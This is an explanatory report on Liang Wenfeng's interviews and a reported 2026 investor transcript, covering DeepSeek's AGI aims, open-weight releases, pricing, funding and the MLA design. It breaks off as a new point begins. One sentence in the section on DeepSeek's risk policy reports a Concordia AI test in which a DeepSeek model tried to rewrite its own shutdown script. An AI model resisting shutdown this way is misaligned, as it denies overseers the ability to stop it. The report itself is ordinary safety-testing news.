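# Liang Wenfeng's interviews on AGI, open source and Chinese innovation

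## What are the interviews, and why did Liang say DeepSeek pursues AGI rather than applications?

Liang Wenfeng is a Chinese entrepreneur who founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades using mathematical models, and DeepSeek, which develops large language models. DeepSeek became famous outside China in January 2025, when its R1 model performed about as well as leading American systems at what looked like a fraction of the cost, and technology shares fell around the world. Liang seldom talks to the press, and two long interviews, from May 2023 and July 2024, are still the main public record of why he runs the company as he does. In both, he said DeepSeek was aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and would leave applications to others. He gave no exact definition of AGI in either interview, but the term roughly means an AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people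 do.

Liang comes from Zhanjiang, in the southern province of Guangdong, where his father taught elementary school. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng is world's richest creator of AI models* (2026), he studied electronic engineering at Zhejiang University, began trading with two classmates during the global financial crisis, and later set up High-Flyer with them. The fund was founded in 2015 and had grown to about 100 billion yuan by 2021.

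High-Flyer also bought an unusual amount of computing hardware. In *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), the journalist Yu Lili (于丽丽) described two of its machines. Firefly I cost about 200 million yuan and held 1,100 GPUs (the chips that train AI models), and Firefly II cost 1 billion yuan and held about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. At the time, no more than five companies in China had over 10,000 GPUs, and people in the industry commonly considered 10,000 A100s the minimum for training a large model from scratch. Liang told Yu that he had no hidden business plan. He said that pure quantitative investing needs only a few GPUs and that he mostly wanted to find out what AI could do. In 2023, High-Flyer turned its model-building group into a separate company, DeepSeek, which it funded.

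### Two interviews and a leak

Yu conducted both interviews for Waves (暗涌, called An Yong or DarkWaves in some translations), a publication of the Chinese business outlet 36Kr. They appeared on 23 May 2023 and 17 July 2024. Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters story from January 2025, mentions only these two. A translator who signs as Cosmia Nebula translated both into English, and the newsletter ChinaTalk translated the second. The introduction to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* places the interview in "this past July" and mentions R1-Lite-Preview, an early version of R1, so the translation came out in late 2024, before R1 made the company famous.

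A third text needs more caution. Liang talked for about four hours with investors in DeepSeek's first outside funding round. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence* dates the meeting to 20 May 2026. A transcript spread on Chinese social media that July. DeepSeek did not confirm it, as Feng (2026) noted in the South China Morning Post, and the fullest Chinese version, *梁文锋四小时投资者交流会实录全文(完整版)* ("full record of Liang Wenfeng's four-hour investor meeting"), opens with a notice to the same effect. Bloomberg could not verify the text either, but its article *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reported that DeepSeek had suspended a second funding round, partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of what he had told investors in the first.

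That makes it likely that he said something of the kind, but it doesn't confirm any particular sentence, and parts of the transcript are garbled. In one exchange an investor asks about catching up with "Office" and "MIS", which are probably Opus and Mythos, two models from the American company Anthropic.

### The argument in 2023

Yu began by asking why a hedge fund wanted to build large models. Liang replied that AGI was probably one of the hardest things his team could try next, so for them the question was how to do it and not why. DeepSeek would start with language models, which he thought were probably a necessary step, and add models with vision later.

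Liang's reason for starting with language was a conjecture. He told Yu that language may be the essence of human intelligence, and that what people experience as thinking may really be the weaving of language in their heads. If so, human-like AGI could grow out of language models. He offered no evidence for this and presented it as something to test. When asked what excited him most about the project, he said it was finding out whether the conjecture was true.

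The conjecture is a reason to build language models, but not a reason to avoid selling products built on them. Liang's argument for that was about timing. The methods were in published papers and code, so he expected both large companies and startups to have their own language models by 2024, with nobody far ahead. He also expected that the barrier to building applications would keep falling, and that a startup could enter that market at any point in the next twenty years. If he was right, DeepSeek would lose little by waiting to build applications.

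Research was expensive. A company can replicate an existing model in a few training attempts or by adjusting open code, but to understand why the model works, it has to run and compare many experiments, which takes more computing power and better people. After talking to outside funders about this work, Liang thought a company that put research first would have trouble raising money from venture capitalists, many of whom needed an exit and wanted products on sale quickly. DeepSeek would have to rely on High-Flyer's research budget, and the fund could if necessary redirect some of the hundreds of millions of yuan it gave to charity each year.

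When Yu said that this was a crazy thing for a commercial company to do, Liang more or less agreed. He said he probably couldn't find a commercial reason for it, because basic research has such a low return on investment. OpenAI's first backers hadn't been thinking about returns either. So in 2023 Liang's reason for pursuing AGI was curiosity, and he already owned the chips.

### The argument in 2024

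A year later, people were using DeepSeek-V2, and its low price had started a price war among Chinese developers. Yu asked again about applications, and Liang said more this time about how the industry would divide up. He thought the technology, but not applications, was going through an explosion of innovation. In the long run, he said, DeepSeek would supply the basic models, and other companies would build products for businesses and consumers on top of them. If that whole chain formed, DeepSeek would not need to make applications, though it still could if necessary, as long as research came first.

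Liang also used the goal of AGI to explain why DeepSeek developed new model designs. A company that only wants applications can sensibly copy the design of Llama, Meta's openly published model, and release a product quickly. DeepSeek wanted AGI and had limited resources, so it needed designs that got more capability out of the same computing power. The goal also helped with hiring, he said, because the best people want to work on the hardest problems and few Chinese companies offered such work.

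Yu pointed out that rival startups were pursuing research and revenue together, since a technical lead never lasts. In ChinaTalk's translation, Liang dismissed such business patterns as products of the previous generation. He said that using the logic of the internet business to predict how AI will make money was like discussing General Electric and Coca-Cola when Pony Ma was starting Tencent, which became one of China's largest internet companies. This is a fair objection to confident business plans, but it does less to show that a company can do without one. A rival founder could have agreed that the internet is a poor guide and still needed income to pay for the next training run, whereas Liang had funding from High-Flyer.

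On the route to AGI he was tentative, and said there was no agreed roadmap even inside the company. DeepSeek had placed bets in three directions:

- Mathematics and code, which he compared to the game of Go. Answers in these fields can be checked, so a system might teach itself to a very high level.
- Multimodality, meaning models that handle images and other kinds of input besides text. AGI might require contact with the real human world.
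- Natural language itself.

As for when, it could be "two, five, or ten years", and in any case within our lifetimes.

### The roadmap in the transcript

By May 2026, according to the transcript, Liang was no longer tentative. He told investors that the road to AGI was fairly clear and described it as a staircase in which every step rests on the one below. The first step was language models. The next, which he dated to the previous year, was chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers. The step for 2026 was agents, models that carry out tasks by taking a series of actions. He expected continual learning next, then models that can develop their own successors, and finally robots.

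He spent longest on continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training. According to the transcript, he argued that current AI already does better than people when given complete instructions and all the relevant background, but that nobody can provide all of that. After a new employee has spent two months getting to know the company, a manager can say "fetch Xiao Wang" and the employee knows who that is. An AI has to be told who Xiao Wang is, what his job is, where he sits and how to approach him. A model that could spend two months learning as the employee did could replace the employee, but he admitted that no one had found a method that really worked.

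Liang does not define AGI in the interviews, but he comes close in the transcript. Leaving robots aside, he said he hoped AGI would help him build the next version of the model. He told investors that many people at DeepSeek wanted each new model to be useful to DeepSeek first and to customers second, because that was the fastest way to AGI. He expected progress to be gradual but non-linear, since AI would speed up the research that produces better AI.

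Liang put robots last to save effort. Building them now would take a great deal of data and labour, whereas models that can do research could later do most of that work. This point is easy to miss in the English excerpts that the consultancy Momentum Works published in its newsletter, The Low Down. There, Liang talks about solving continual learning first and "general intelligence" afterwards, which is odd if continual learning is a step towards general intelligence. The Chinese text has the same wording. But he then says that doing it by hand now would be tiring and bitter work, which is what he says about robots earlier in the meeting, so "general intelligence" is probably a slip for "embodied intelligence", the usual Chinese term for AI in robots.

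The staircase differs from the three bets of 2024 in two ways. First, the bet on mathematics and code had paid off but was not enough. According to the transcript, Liang said that chain-of-thought reasoning had overtaken the best humans at olympiad problems and programming without reaching AGI. Second, multimodality had become less important to him. In 2024 he thought AGI might require it, but in the transcript it is a "component" (组件), on a level with search. DeepSeek was working on it and would build it into later versions of its V4 model because consumers want it, but it was not part of the main line. He also put video generation outside the main line, though he thought it a good business, and saw no need for world models (systems that learn to simulate their surroundings) at this stage. This is partly a return to his 2023 view, when he guessed that language was the essence of intelligence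 and planned to add vision afterwards.

Liang gives no date for AGI in the transcript, although the investors asked for one. The shortest of his three earlier estimates, two years, ended in July 2026, two months after he told the investors that the next step was still unsolved.

His reasons for neglecting products had also become something like a strategy. According to the transcript, he compared the commercial opportunities of the past two years to sesame seeds and AGI to a watermelon. DeepSeek would pick up the seeds it happened to pass but would not stop for them. He said that anyone who had brought him a product plan in the previous three years would have been wasting his time, because the technology changed too fast. He pointed to early 2025, when users flocked to DeepSeek after R1 even though it had not tried to attract them. A few people ran the API, which provided paid access to models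 on DeepSeek's own computers, with no sales staff or customer service.

This resembles what Liang said in 2023, but research and applications had become harder to separate. Asked about specialised products for finance or medicine, he gave them low priority and said the most important thing at this stage was a coding agent. Companies pay for coding agents, but a lab would also use one to speed up its own research, so by his account DeepSeek could build one while still pursuing AGI.

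### The money

At the time of both interviews, Liang could put research first because he did not depend on investors. In July 2024 he told Yu that DeepSeek had no short-term plans to raise money. He said the problem was the American ban on shipments of advanced chips and had never been money. He added that more investment does not mean more innovation, or the big companies would already own all of it. He continued to hold off on raising money for a while after R1. GZERO Media's *DeepSeek says no to outside investment for now* cited a Wall Street Journal report that he was putting off would-be investors, including Tencent and Alibaba.

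In June 2026 Liang accepted outside investment in DeepSeek. Levi Li (2026), in *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise*, reported a first round of more than 50 billion yuan at a valuation above $50 billion. A Chinese article translated by the newsletter Sinocism (2026) lists the main contributions: 20 billion yuan from Liang himself, 10 billion from Tencent, 5 billion from the battery maker CATL, 3 billion each from NetEase, JD.com and IDG Capital, and 1 billion from a state fund for the AI industry. Liang was the largest investor, with about 40 percent of the total, and The Straits Times put his stake after the round at roughly 78 percent.

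Talks on a second round began within weeks, but Liang suspended them in July over the leak. DeepSeek had been seeking at least 10 billion yuan. In early August, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly reopens talks on a RMB50 billion second funding round* (2026) put the new target at 50 billion yuan. By the end of October, the reported figure was 105.5 billion yuan from nearly 30 investors, according to a story in The Information relayed by the Chinese finance site 金融界 in *曝DeepSeek第二轮融资1055亿元* (2026). Tencent had invested another 10 billion yuan, and CATL and its chairman had together invested 10 billion.

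DeepSeek has not published the amount, but company registry records are consistent with it. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reported that the new investors' vehicle holds 17.3 percent of the company, which was valued at about 615.5 billion yuan, so its stake is worth about 106 billion yuan. If Liang bought none of the new shares, he would still own close to two thirds of DeepSeek.

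It is easy to argue that Liang has given up the goal of AGI. The article that Sinocism translated describes the first funding round as a break with his principle of "no fundraising, no IPO, no commercialization". In 2023 he thought that investors who needed an exit were a bad match for research, but he now has dozens of investors, many of them investment firms that will want one. Fan and Li reported in July that DeepSeek was preparing to list on the stock market and might file before the end of the year. According to the transcript, Liang, who had earlier said that he couldn't find a commercial reason for the work, told investors that business revenue mattered because the company might one day have to live on it, and that in the worst case selling API access could support a listed company by itself.

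But the principle is stricter than anything he told Waves. In 2023 he was already looking for funders, and in 2024 he ruled out raising money only for the short term. He did insist that research came first, and little suggests this has changed. Fan and Li reported that DeepSeek's management told prospective investors that research would take priority over short-term commercialisation, and that in at least one meeting Liang promised to keep pursuing AGI and publishing open models. According to the transcript, he wanted to spend the money on chips as fast as he could at a reasonable price, and would have been delighted to spend all of it in six months. Even the whole 50 billion yuan, he said, would not pay for training a model as large as the biggest American ones. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, an August 2026 essay, also reads the transcript as the plan of someone who thinks commercial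 incentives can serve a research goal.

Liang also had a motive for the funding round that had less to do with chips. According to the transcript, he said that his one core interest was keeping the team together and that losing people was the biggest risk DeepSeek faced. Its researchers had come out of curiosity, but the company had found that it also needed to pay them like its rivals. Liang said the round had largely removed the risk of losing them, because staff now held share options worth a good deal of money.

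All of this comes from what Liang told potential investors, or from people who heard him. Still, the terms of the deals support the second reading better than the first. Liang put in two fifths of the first round himself and kept enough of the company to outvote everyone else, which a founder who had given up on research for returns wouldn't usually do. But he did give up the claim that money was never the problem. A listing would be a harder test of his commitment to research, since public shareholders can sell when they lose patience. According to the transcript, when he was asked in the meeting how he would balance AGI against the capital markets, he said he thought he could have both. ChinaTalk wrote that he reportedly pushed the listing back after the leak.

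## Why did he say DeepSeek gives its models away, and has it kept doing so?

Liang has promised to publish DeepSeek's models for as long as he has talked about the company, and so far he has done so. But both the promise and his reasons for it have changed over the years.

In 2023, before DeepSeek had released a model, Yu asked Liang about his business model. Liang said DeepSeek could share most of its training results publicly and still make money, and "most" left him room to keep some private. He wanted even a small app to be able to use large models cheaply, and he didn't want a few people and companies to monopolise the technology. He said the big companies might tie their models to their own platforms, but DeepSeek's would be open.

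A year later, Yu pointed out that OpenAI and the French company Mistral had both started with open source and then moved to closed source, and asked if DeepSeek would do the same. Liang replied, in ChinaTalk's translation, "We will not change to closed source." He thought it was more important to have a strong technical ecosystem first. This is the firmest version of the promise, although "first" leaves open whether DeepSeek would stay open source once that ecosystem exists.

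In the May 2026 transcript, he says that DeepSeek will publish its models and that even the strongest one will "probably" (可能) be open. He sees no certain benefit in closing them, and asks what ByteDance has gained by keeping its own model closed. He also tells the investors that DeepSeek publishes the same models it runs for its customers and does not keep a better version for itself.

### Won't rivals copy it?

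In 2024 Yu asked how a company could protect itself if it gave away its innovations. She expected rivals to quickly copy MLA, a new design that had helped to lower V2's running costs. Liang's answer, together with his remark about the ecosystem, comes to four claims:

1. Secrecy gives only a temporary advantage when a technology is this disruptive. OpenAI is closed, and that can't stop others from catching up.
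2. The lasting advantage is the team. People learn by doing the work, and together they build up know-how and a culture that can innovate again.
3. Publishing costs DeepSeek nothing and helps it attract researchers, who are proud when others follow their work. Liang called open source more of a cultural behaviour than a commercial one.
4. A strong technical ecosystem, with other companies building on DeepSeek's models, has to come first.

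Yu later reminded Liang that he didn't believe in absolute technical secrets. Liang agreed that there were none, but said that copying takes time and money. He said Nvidia's graphics cards are easy to replicate in theory, but that a rival would have to put together a team and catch up with the next generation, so Nvidia is still well protected.

The third claim is the weakest. If copying takes time, a company that publishes its design gives up some of that time. Temporary advantages can also be worth a lot, as when drug companies make fortunes before their patents expire. And Nvidia is an odd example, since it does not publish its chip designs.

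The argument is stronger if most of the difficulty lies in things a paper can't teach. Liang relied on this point more in 2026. According to the transcript, he said that even if DeepSeek told everyone everything, other companies would struggle to run its models well, and even more to run them cheaply.

### The price war

DeepSeek released V2 in May 2024 at 1 yuan per million tokens. Yu put this at about a seventh of the cost of Meta's Llama 3 70B and a seventieth of the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Liang told her that DeepSeek's principle was to neither subsidise its prices nor make exorbitant profits, and that this price was slightly above cost. Costs had fallen because of its research into new designs, and he thought everyone should be able to afford AI. He said taking users from rivals was not the main purpose.

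Zhipu AI, another Chinese startup, cut its prices five days later. ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed. Liang didn't think Zhipu had matched DeepSeek, because it had only cut the price of an entry-level product. By his account, ByteDance was the first to cut the price of its flagship model to DeepSeek's level, and this led the others to cut their prices too.

He told Yu he was very surprised, because he hadn't realised how sensitive everyone was about price and hadn't expected any of the big companies, with their much higher costs, to sell at a loss. This matters because in his later argument about open models, he assumes that companies with higher costs can't compete with DeepSeek on price.

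### The ten-month payback

By 2026 Liang had a more specific idea of a reasonable profit. According to the transcript, DeepSeek sets its API prices so that newly bought equipment pays for itself in about ten months. This sounds like much more than "slightly above cost". One investor said at the meeting that the profit was too high, and Liang agreed there was room to cut prices.

He also said that he could charge much more, because at these prices customers would use about as many tokens if the price doubled, and DeepSeek's revenue would nearly double. Instead, DeepSeek had cut the price of one model by three quarters, and people cheered in the company's group chat.

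Liang called this restraint, and thought it was good strategy. If AI comes to account for a fifth of the economy, a company that wants 5 percent of GDP will lose to one that would settle for 1 percent, which will lose to one that would settle for 0.1 percent, until the share is too small to sustain a company. A company therefore needs a way to limit its own gains, and publishing its models is one. This argument is plausible when rivals offer similar products, but less convincing when one product is clearly better. The closed American labs charge more than DeepSeek and are still ahead.

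His more practical argument, which depends on how much each card earns, was that publishing would not reduce DeepSeek's revenue. Liang told the investors that Nvidia's cards can be written off over five years. If a card earns back its price every ten months, it brings in about six times its price over the five years. Liang called this a sixfold profit, but subtracting the card's price leaves about five times, before electricity and staff costs. The estimate also holds only if token prices don't fall during that time. For Huawei's cards, which he expected to last three years at most, the same calculation gives revenue of 3.6 times their price.

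Anyone can download an open model and sell access to it, so other companies could undercut DeepSeek. Suppose DeepSeek spends 1 yuan to process some amount of text and charges 6. Liang suggested that the same work might cost an outside host 20, so the host would lose money if it matched DeepSeek's price. But if DeepSeek charged 100, the host could charge 50 and make a large profit. Liang concluded that open models are a problem for a company that wants a hundredfold profit but not for one that is happy with sixfold.

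But earlier in the meeting he gave a much lower figure, when he guessed that Alibaba's or Tencent's costs were "several times" DeepSeek's. That may not be enough to make hosting at DeepSeek's price unprofitable. A host with three times DeepSeek's costs would earn back what it paid for its equipment in thirty months, and twice that amount in five years. With six times DeepSeek's costs, it would just break even after five years. The price war also showed that a big company may be willing to lose money.

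### Do the figures support him?

DeepSeek published revenue and cost figures in February 2025. ChinaTalk reports that R1's API earned $562,027 on an average day at a profit margin of 545 percent, which would make revenue about 6.5 times costs. That is very close to what Liang told the investors. But in its own post, DeepSeek called this revenue theoretical. It had assumed that every token was charged at R1's price, when many people were using its website and app for free and its V3 model was cheaper. DeepSeek said its actual revenue was substantially lower. It also counted only chip rental as a cost. So R1's list price allowed a sixfold margin over chip rental, but the figures don't show that DeepSeek earned it.

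When R1 came out, American hosts such as Together AI and Fireworks charged several times as much for it as DeepSeek did, which fits Liang's argument. But this is weak evidence about the hosts' costs, because some customers would pay extra to keep their data out of China.

DeepSeek's margin may have grown since then. In October 2026 it disclosed that each card running its V4.1 Flash model brought in $38 an hour at off-peak prices, according to 华尔街见闻's *DeepSeek全面开源推理框架* (2026). At that rate a card would earn about $277,000 in ten months. Even if the card and its share of the other equipment cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in less than four months. A card probably can't keep up that rate constantly, and the figure is again calculated from list prices. But if it is roughly right, outside hosts have more room to undercut DeepSeek than Liang's sixfold margin implies.

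They would still have to match its efficiency, which depends heavily on not repeating work. When someone continues a long conversation, a model would normally have to process all the earlier text again, but DeepSeek stores the results and reuses them. Using figures DeepSeek released that December, 大G看科技 (2026), in *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码，单卡每小时收入118元，国产算力大模型全链条跑通*, found that 97.2 percent of the input to V4.1 Flash was repeated text. DeepSeek charged 0.02 yuan per million tokens for repeated text and 1 yuan for new text, so the average was less than 0.05 yuan per million tokens, about a twentieth of V2's price in 2024.

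By the same calculation, reusing results lets a card process about 36 times as much input. A host that couldn't reuse results might well have costs twenty times DeepSeek's, as Liang suggested. But the data cover only two hours and one model, and the calculation assumes the cards were 80 percent busy.

The same release reported revenue of 118 yuan per card-hour on Huawei's Ascend cards, against 318 yuan on comparable Nvidia cards. At those rates, a Huawei card would be as good a buy only if it cost little more than a third as much to own and run. 财新网's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾平台生产级推理代码 每卡每小时收入118元* (2026) confirms that DeepSeek used off-peak API prices for the Ascend figure.

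### What DeepSeek has released

ChinaTalk reported in August 2026 that DeepSeek had released all its models since R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them without paying a fee. DeepSeek has continued to publish weights since then. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026), a round-up of open models, includes an October version of V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek has also published papers describing its methods, but not its training data.

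DeepSeek has recently gone further than Liang's original promise. In October 2026 it released DeepInfer, the software it uses to run its models, and said it would add the code for future models, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek announces open-sourcing inference framework DeepInfer to reduce compute costs, energy consumption* (2026). It also released a tool that makes other hosts' versions of its models behave like its own API. On 1 December it added the code it uses on Huawei's chips. Faisal (2026) gives the licence as Apache 2.0, which is also permissive, in *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950*.

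This fits what Liang reportedly told the investors in May. He said his only worry about other companies running DeepSeek's models was that they might get the details wrong or find it too expensive. If a competitor couldn't reproduce something, he said, DeepSeek would explain how.

Discussing the Huawei release in Science and Technology Daily's *DeepSeek再开源，这次又突破了什么？* (2026), Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at the CCID institute, said that DeepSeek had still not fully published several parts of its service, including the system that stores and reuses results across many machines. DeepSeek had described its storage system in October, but other hosts would still have to build some of this themselves. Because reusing results saves so much money, the gap helps protect DeepSeek's margin, whether or not DeepSeek left it for that reason.

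### What could override the promise

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy that could stop it from releasing its best models. It will compare each new model with the strongest open model and with the leading closed ones in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Whether it can publish the weights depends on the results.

| Tier | Ability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
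|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | The model passes the usual safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below the leading closed models | DeepSeek analyses and reduces the risks, and its ethics committee approves |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | DeepSeek also documents a sufficient safety margin below its "red lines", the risks it will not accept |

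TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes that DeepSeek assigns a model a separate tier for each area, so one with unremarkable overall scores could still be in L3 for cyberattacks. If the risk is too high, DeepSeek can delay the release, release another version instead or remove the dangerous abilities, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

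DeepSeek decides separately whether to offer a model through its own service. Liu Xiaojie (刘晓洁, 2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains that a developer has less control over a model once its weights are published, and that the safety filters on the developer's servers don't come with them. DeepSeek will therefore turn those filters off when it tests models it wants to publish. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that in a Concordia AI test, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 percent of the time without filters and 12 percent with them.

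DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights. But the strictest rules apply once it catches up with the closed labs, so its strongest model is the one it is most likely to withhold. It could then offer customers a better model than the one it publishes, even though Liang told investors it would not do this.

If DeepSeek keeps a model closed, outsiders may also find it hard to tell whether it did so for safety or for revenue. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that the ethics committee will have at least seven members, drawn from teams such as management, legal and product, and may invite outside experts. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and does not commit to publishing its full safety analyses for the top tier.

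The Chinese government could also intervene. In October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls that would require companies to get approval before sharing frontier AI models and some other technologies abroad. Brand and Lambert thought people had overreacted, because this was only a proposal and open-source technology would get automatic approval. Some people they trust on the subject thought the ministry might care less about frontier models than about stopping Western companies from buying Chinese startups such as Manus.

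If approval really were automatic, the controls would change little for DeepSeek. But Brand and Lambert note that many observers worry the government could later use the same framework to regulate the industry.

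## What did he think kept China a follower, and was he right?

In the 2024 interview, Liang said that people often put Chinese AI one or two years behind American AI, but that the real gap was between originality and imitation. He said that if this didn't change, China would always be a follower.

Liang blamed a habit of leaving invention to others. He told Yu that for more than thirty years, Chinese technology companies had made their money from applications of other people's inventions. They had come to treat Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, as something that fell from the sky, expecting better hardware and software to arrive every 18 months while they lay at home. They now treated scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably with more data and compute, the same way. But he said this progress came from generations of work by a Western-led technical community,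 in which China had hardly taken part. He thought that a richer China should contribute instead of free-riding.

Liang also had a practical reason for thinking someone in China had to work at the frontier. In ChinaTalk's translation, he credits Nvidia's lead to the whole Western technical community and industry, which can see the next generation of technology coming. He says many Chinese chip projects struggled because they lacked such a community and had only "second-hand information".

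Liang thought China remained a follower because its companies lacked confidence and didn't know how to organise talented people. When ChatGPT came out, investors and big companies decided the gap was too large and turned to applications. He didn't think money was the obstacle, since ByteDance and Tencent made large profits.

### Young people and free access to chips

His remedy started with hiring. In 2023 he had told Yu that an experienced person will say without thinking how something should be done, while an inexperienced one has to work it out and may find a solution that suits the current situation. High-Flyer filled most of its core technical jobs with people who had graduated within the previous two years. By Liang's account, DeepSeek-V2 was the work of new graduates, doctoral students on internships and people a few years out of university, none of whom had come back from overseas.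 He conceded that the top fifty people in the field might not be in China, but thought DeepSeek could perhaps train its own.

DeepSeek then mostly left its researchers alone. They chose their own problems and collaborators, and anyone could use the training cluster without approval. When an idea showed promise, managers gave it more people and chips.

Liang expected the rest of society to change more slowly. He said that in the 1990s, parents in his home town would visit his father, a teacher, and say studying was useless because there was so much money to be made in Guangdong. A generation later, the easy money was gone and they had changed their minds. He thought attitudes to research would change in the same way once people saw researchers become successful and famous.

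In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the careers of the people listed as authors on DeepSeek's first five papers. Of the 201 with known affiliations, 111 had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had spent time at an American institution, 31 of them for just one year. This supports Liang's view that China already had most of the people it needed.

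But Zegart and Johnston doubted that the team was so inexperienced. The 31 people who had signed all five papers had a median of 501 citations, against 338 for those who signed a paper on OpenAI's o1 model. Half of the 28 whose careers they could trace had spent time abroad. Since one of the five papers was about V2, this seems to contradict what Liang said about the V2 team.

The study probably exaggerates the team's foreign ties and experience, because its data come from OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research that can confuse people with the same name. Zegart and Johnston list "Wenfeng Liang" among the researchers who moved back and forth between China and the United States, although Waves describes his background as entirely Chinese. They also place one of DeepSeek's core researchers at Pharmaron, which does research for drug companies. Mix-ups like these would add other people's foreign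 affiliations and citations to the team's record.

Johnston and Zegart's June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution covers seven DeepSeek papers and 356 authors. The share with wholly Chinese careers had barely changed, at 145 of 271, but among the 31 authors named on all seven papers it was only 10. The median author now had 681 citations, up from 249. The increase is weak evidence of experience, since part of it came from the attention DeepSeek's papers received in 2025.

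Neither study can show whether Liang's way of organising people works. The May 2026 transcript, which Gelonghui hosts in full, suggests it had begun to cause problems. DeepSeek still tried to keep assigned work to less than half of each person's time. But Liang told the investors he was already changing the structure, and that some departments would need a strict hierarchy because many things couldn't move forward without one. He also said half of the core researchers were labelling data, partly because DeepSeek couldn't afford to buy as much high-quality labelling as the American labs.

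Chinese companies no longer lacked confidence either. In 2024 Liang had complained that they were afraid to work at the frontier. According to the transcript, he now thought that too many of them were building their own basic models and spreading the country's chips too thinly, and that three or four would be enough.

### Multi-head latent attention

Liang's main example of original work was multi-head latent attention (MLA), the new design in V2. He said a young researcher had studied how attention designs had changed over time and thought of trying an alternative. DeepSeek formed a team, which needed several months to make it work. An AI researcher told Waves that most companies would have rejected such an idea at the planning stage, because hardly anyone had managed to improve on the standard design.

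A language model writes one token at a time, using a mechanism called attention to draw on all the earlier tokens. Attention has many "heads" working in parallel. For each earlier token, each head needs two lists of numbers: a key, which determines how relevant the token is, and a value, which carries the information to pass on. The model stores these lists in the KV cache to avoid recalculating them for every new token.

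The cache grows with the length of the conversation, and the chip must read it for every new token. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a DeepSeek paper co-authored by Liang, that the chip then spends its time waiting for memory instead of calculating. A smaller cache lets the same card serve more people or handle longer texts.

Other developers had shrunk the cache by making several heads share the same keys and values, but this made the models somewhat worse. With MLA, the model compresses the keys and values of all the heads into one short list and stores only that. It learns during training how to compress them with little loss.

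*A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (Wang and Kantarcioglu, 2025) compares how much V2 and standard attention store. Suppose a model has *n* heads, and each key or value has *d* numbers. Standard attention stores 2*nd* numbers per token in each layer. V2 stores 4*d* for the compressed list and 0.5*d* for the token's position, which the compressed list can't handle efficiently. The total is 4.5*d* however many heads there are. For a model with 128 heads, that is less than 2 percent of the standard amount.

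In practice the saving was smaller, because most rivals no longer used standard attention. The abstract of DeepSeek's V2 paper, which Zegart and Johnston reprint, gives a reduction of 93.3 percent compared with DeepSeek's previous large model. According to Zhao and colleagues, V3, which uses the same method, stores about 70 kilobytes per token, against 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 328 for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B. A conversation of 100,000 tokens would need about 7 gigabytes with V3 and 52 with the Llama model.

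V2 also used a design called mixture of experts, which splits much of the model into parts called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. V2 has 236 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) but uses only 21 billion for each token. Other developers had already used this design, and DeepSeek refined it by making the experts smaller and using a few of them for every token.

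MLA was a real contribution. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, says it is harder to implement and run than sharing keys and values, but often more attractive for large models and long texts. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) confirms the 70-kilobyte figure, but its researchers had trouble implementing MLA and couldn't measure the benefit. Their difficulty supports Liang's claim that copying a published design still takes time.

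DeepSeek reported that MLA gave better results than standard attention, which is puzzling because compression should lose some information. Wang and Kantarcioglu suspect that the improvement came from MLA's separate handling of position, and note that DeepSeek published no experiment to check this.

### Four times the compute

In the 2024 interview, Liang also estimated how much less efficient Chinese AI was. He thought Chinese developers needed twice the compute for the same result because of weaker model structure and training dynamics (roughly, how well the training process turns computation into ability). They might also be half as efficient with data, needing twice as much training data and twice the compute to process it. Together, the two gaps would mean using four times the compute.

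Liang gave no measurements, but the multiplication works if the two gaps are independent. Training compute is roughly the compute per token times the number of tokens, so doubling both quadruples the total. However, a better design may also help a model learn more from each token, in which case the two gaps overlap and the total is smaller.

Liang was comparing China as a whole, presumably including DeepSeek, with the best abroad. The Chinese text in Waves (暗涌) reads 国内最好的水平和国外最好的相比, "the best level in China compared with the best abroad", which ChinaTalk translates correctly. Cosmia Nebula's translation has "the best domestic or foreign level", which would mean he was comparing DeepSeek with the best developer anywhere.

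This inefficiency makes a shortage of chips worse. A lab with a tenth of a rival's compute that needs four times as much for the same result effectively has a fortieth. Liang couldn't change American export rules, but his researchers could work on efficiency.

### From originality to resources

In 2024 Liang blamed the chip ban, not a lack of money, for DeepSeek's difficulties. Two years later, according to the transcript, he told investors that resources were the only gap between China and the United States. He said Chinese companies couldn't buy enough chips and also invested less capital.

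Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, published in July 2026, quotes a similar sentence from minutes that the Chinese business outlet Yicai had seen. This makes the passage more credible than most of the transcript, though the minutes may have come from the same leak. The transcript also has figures:

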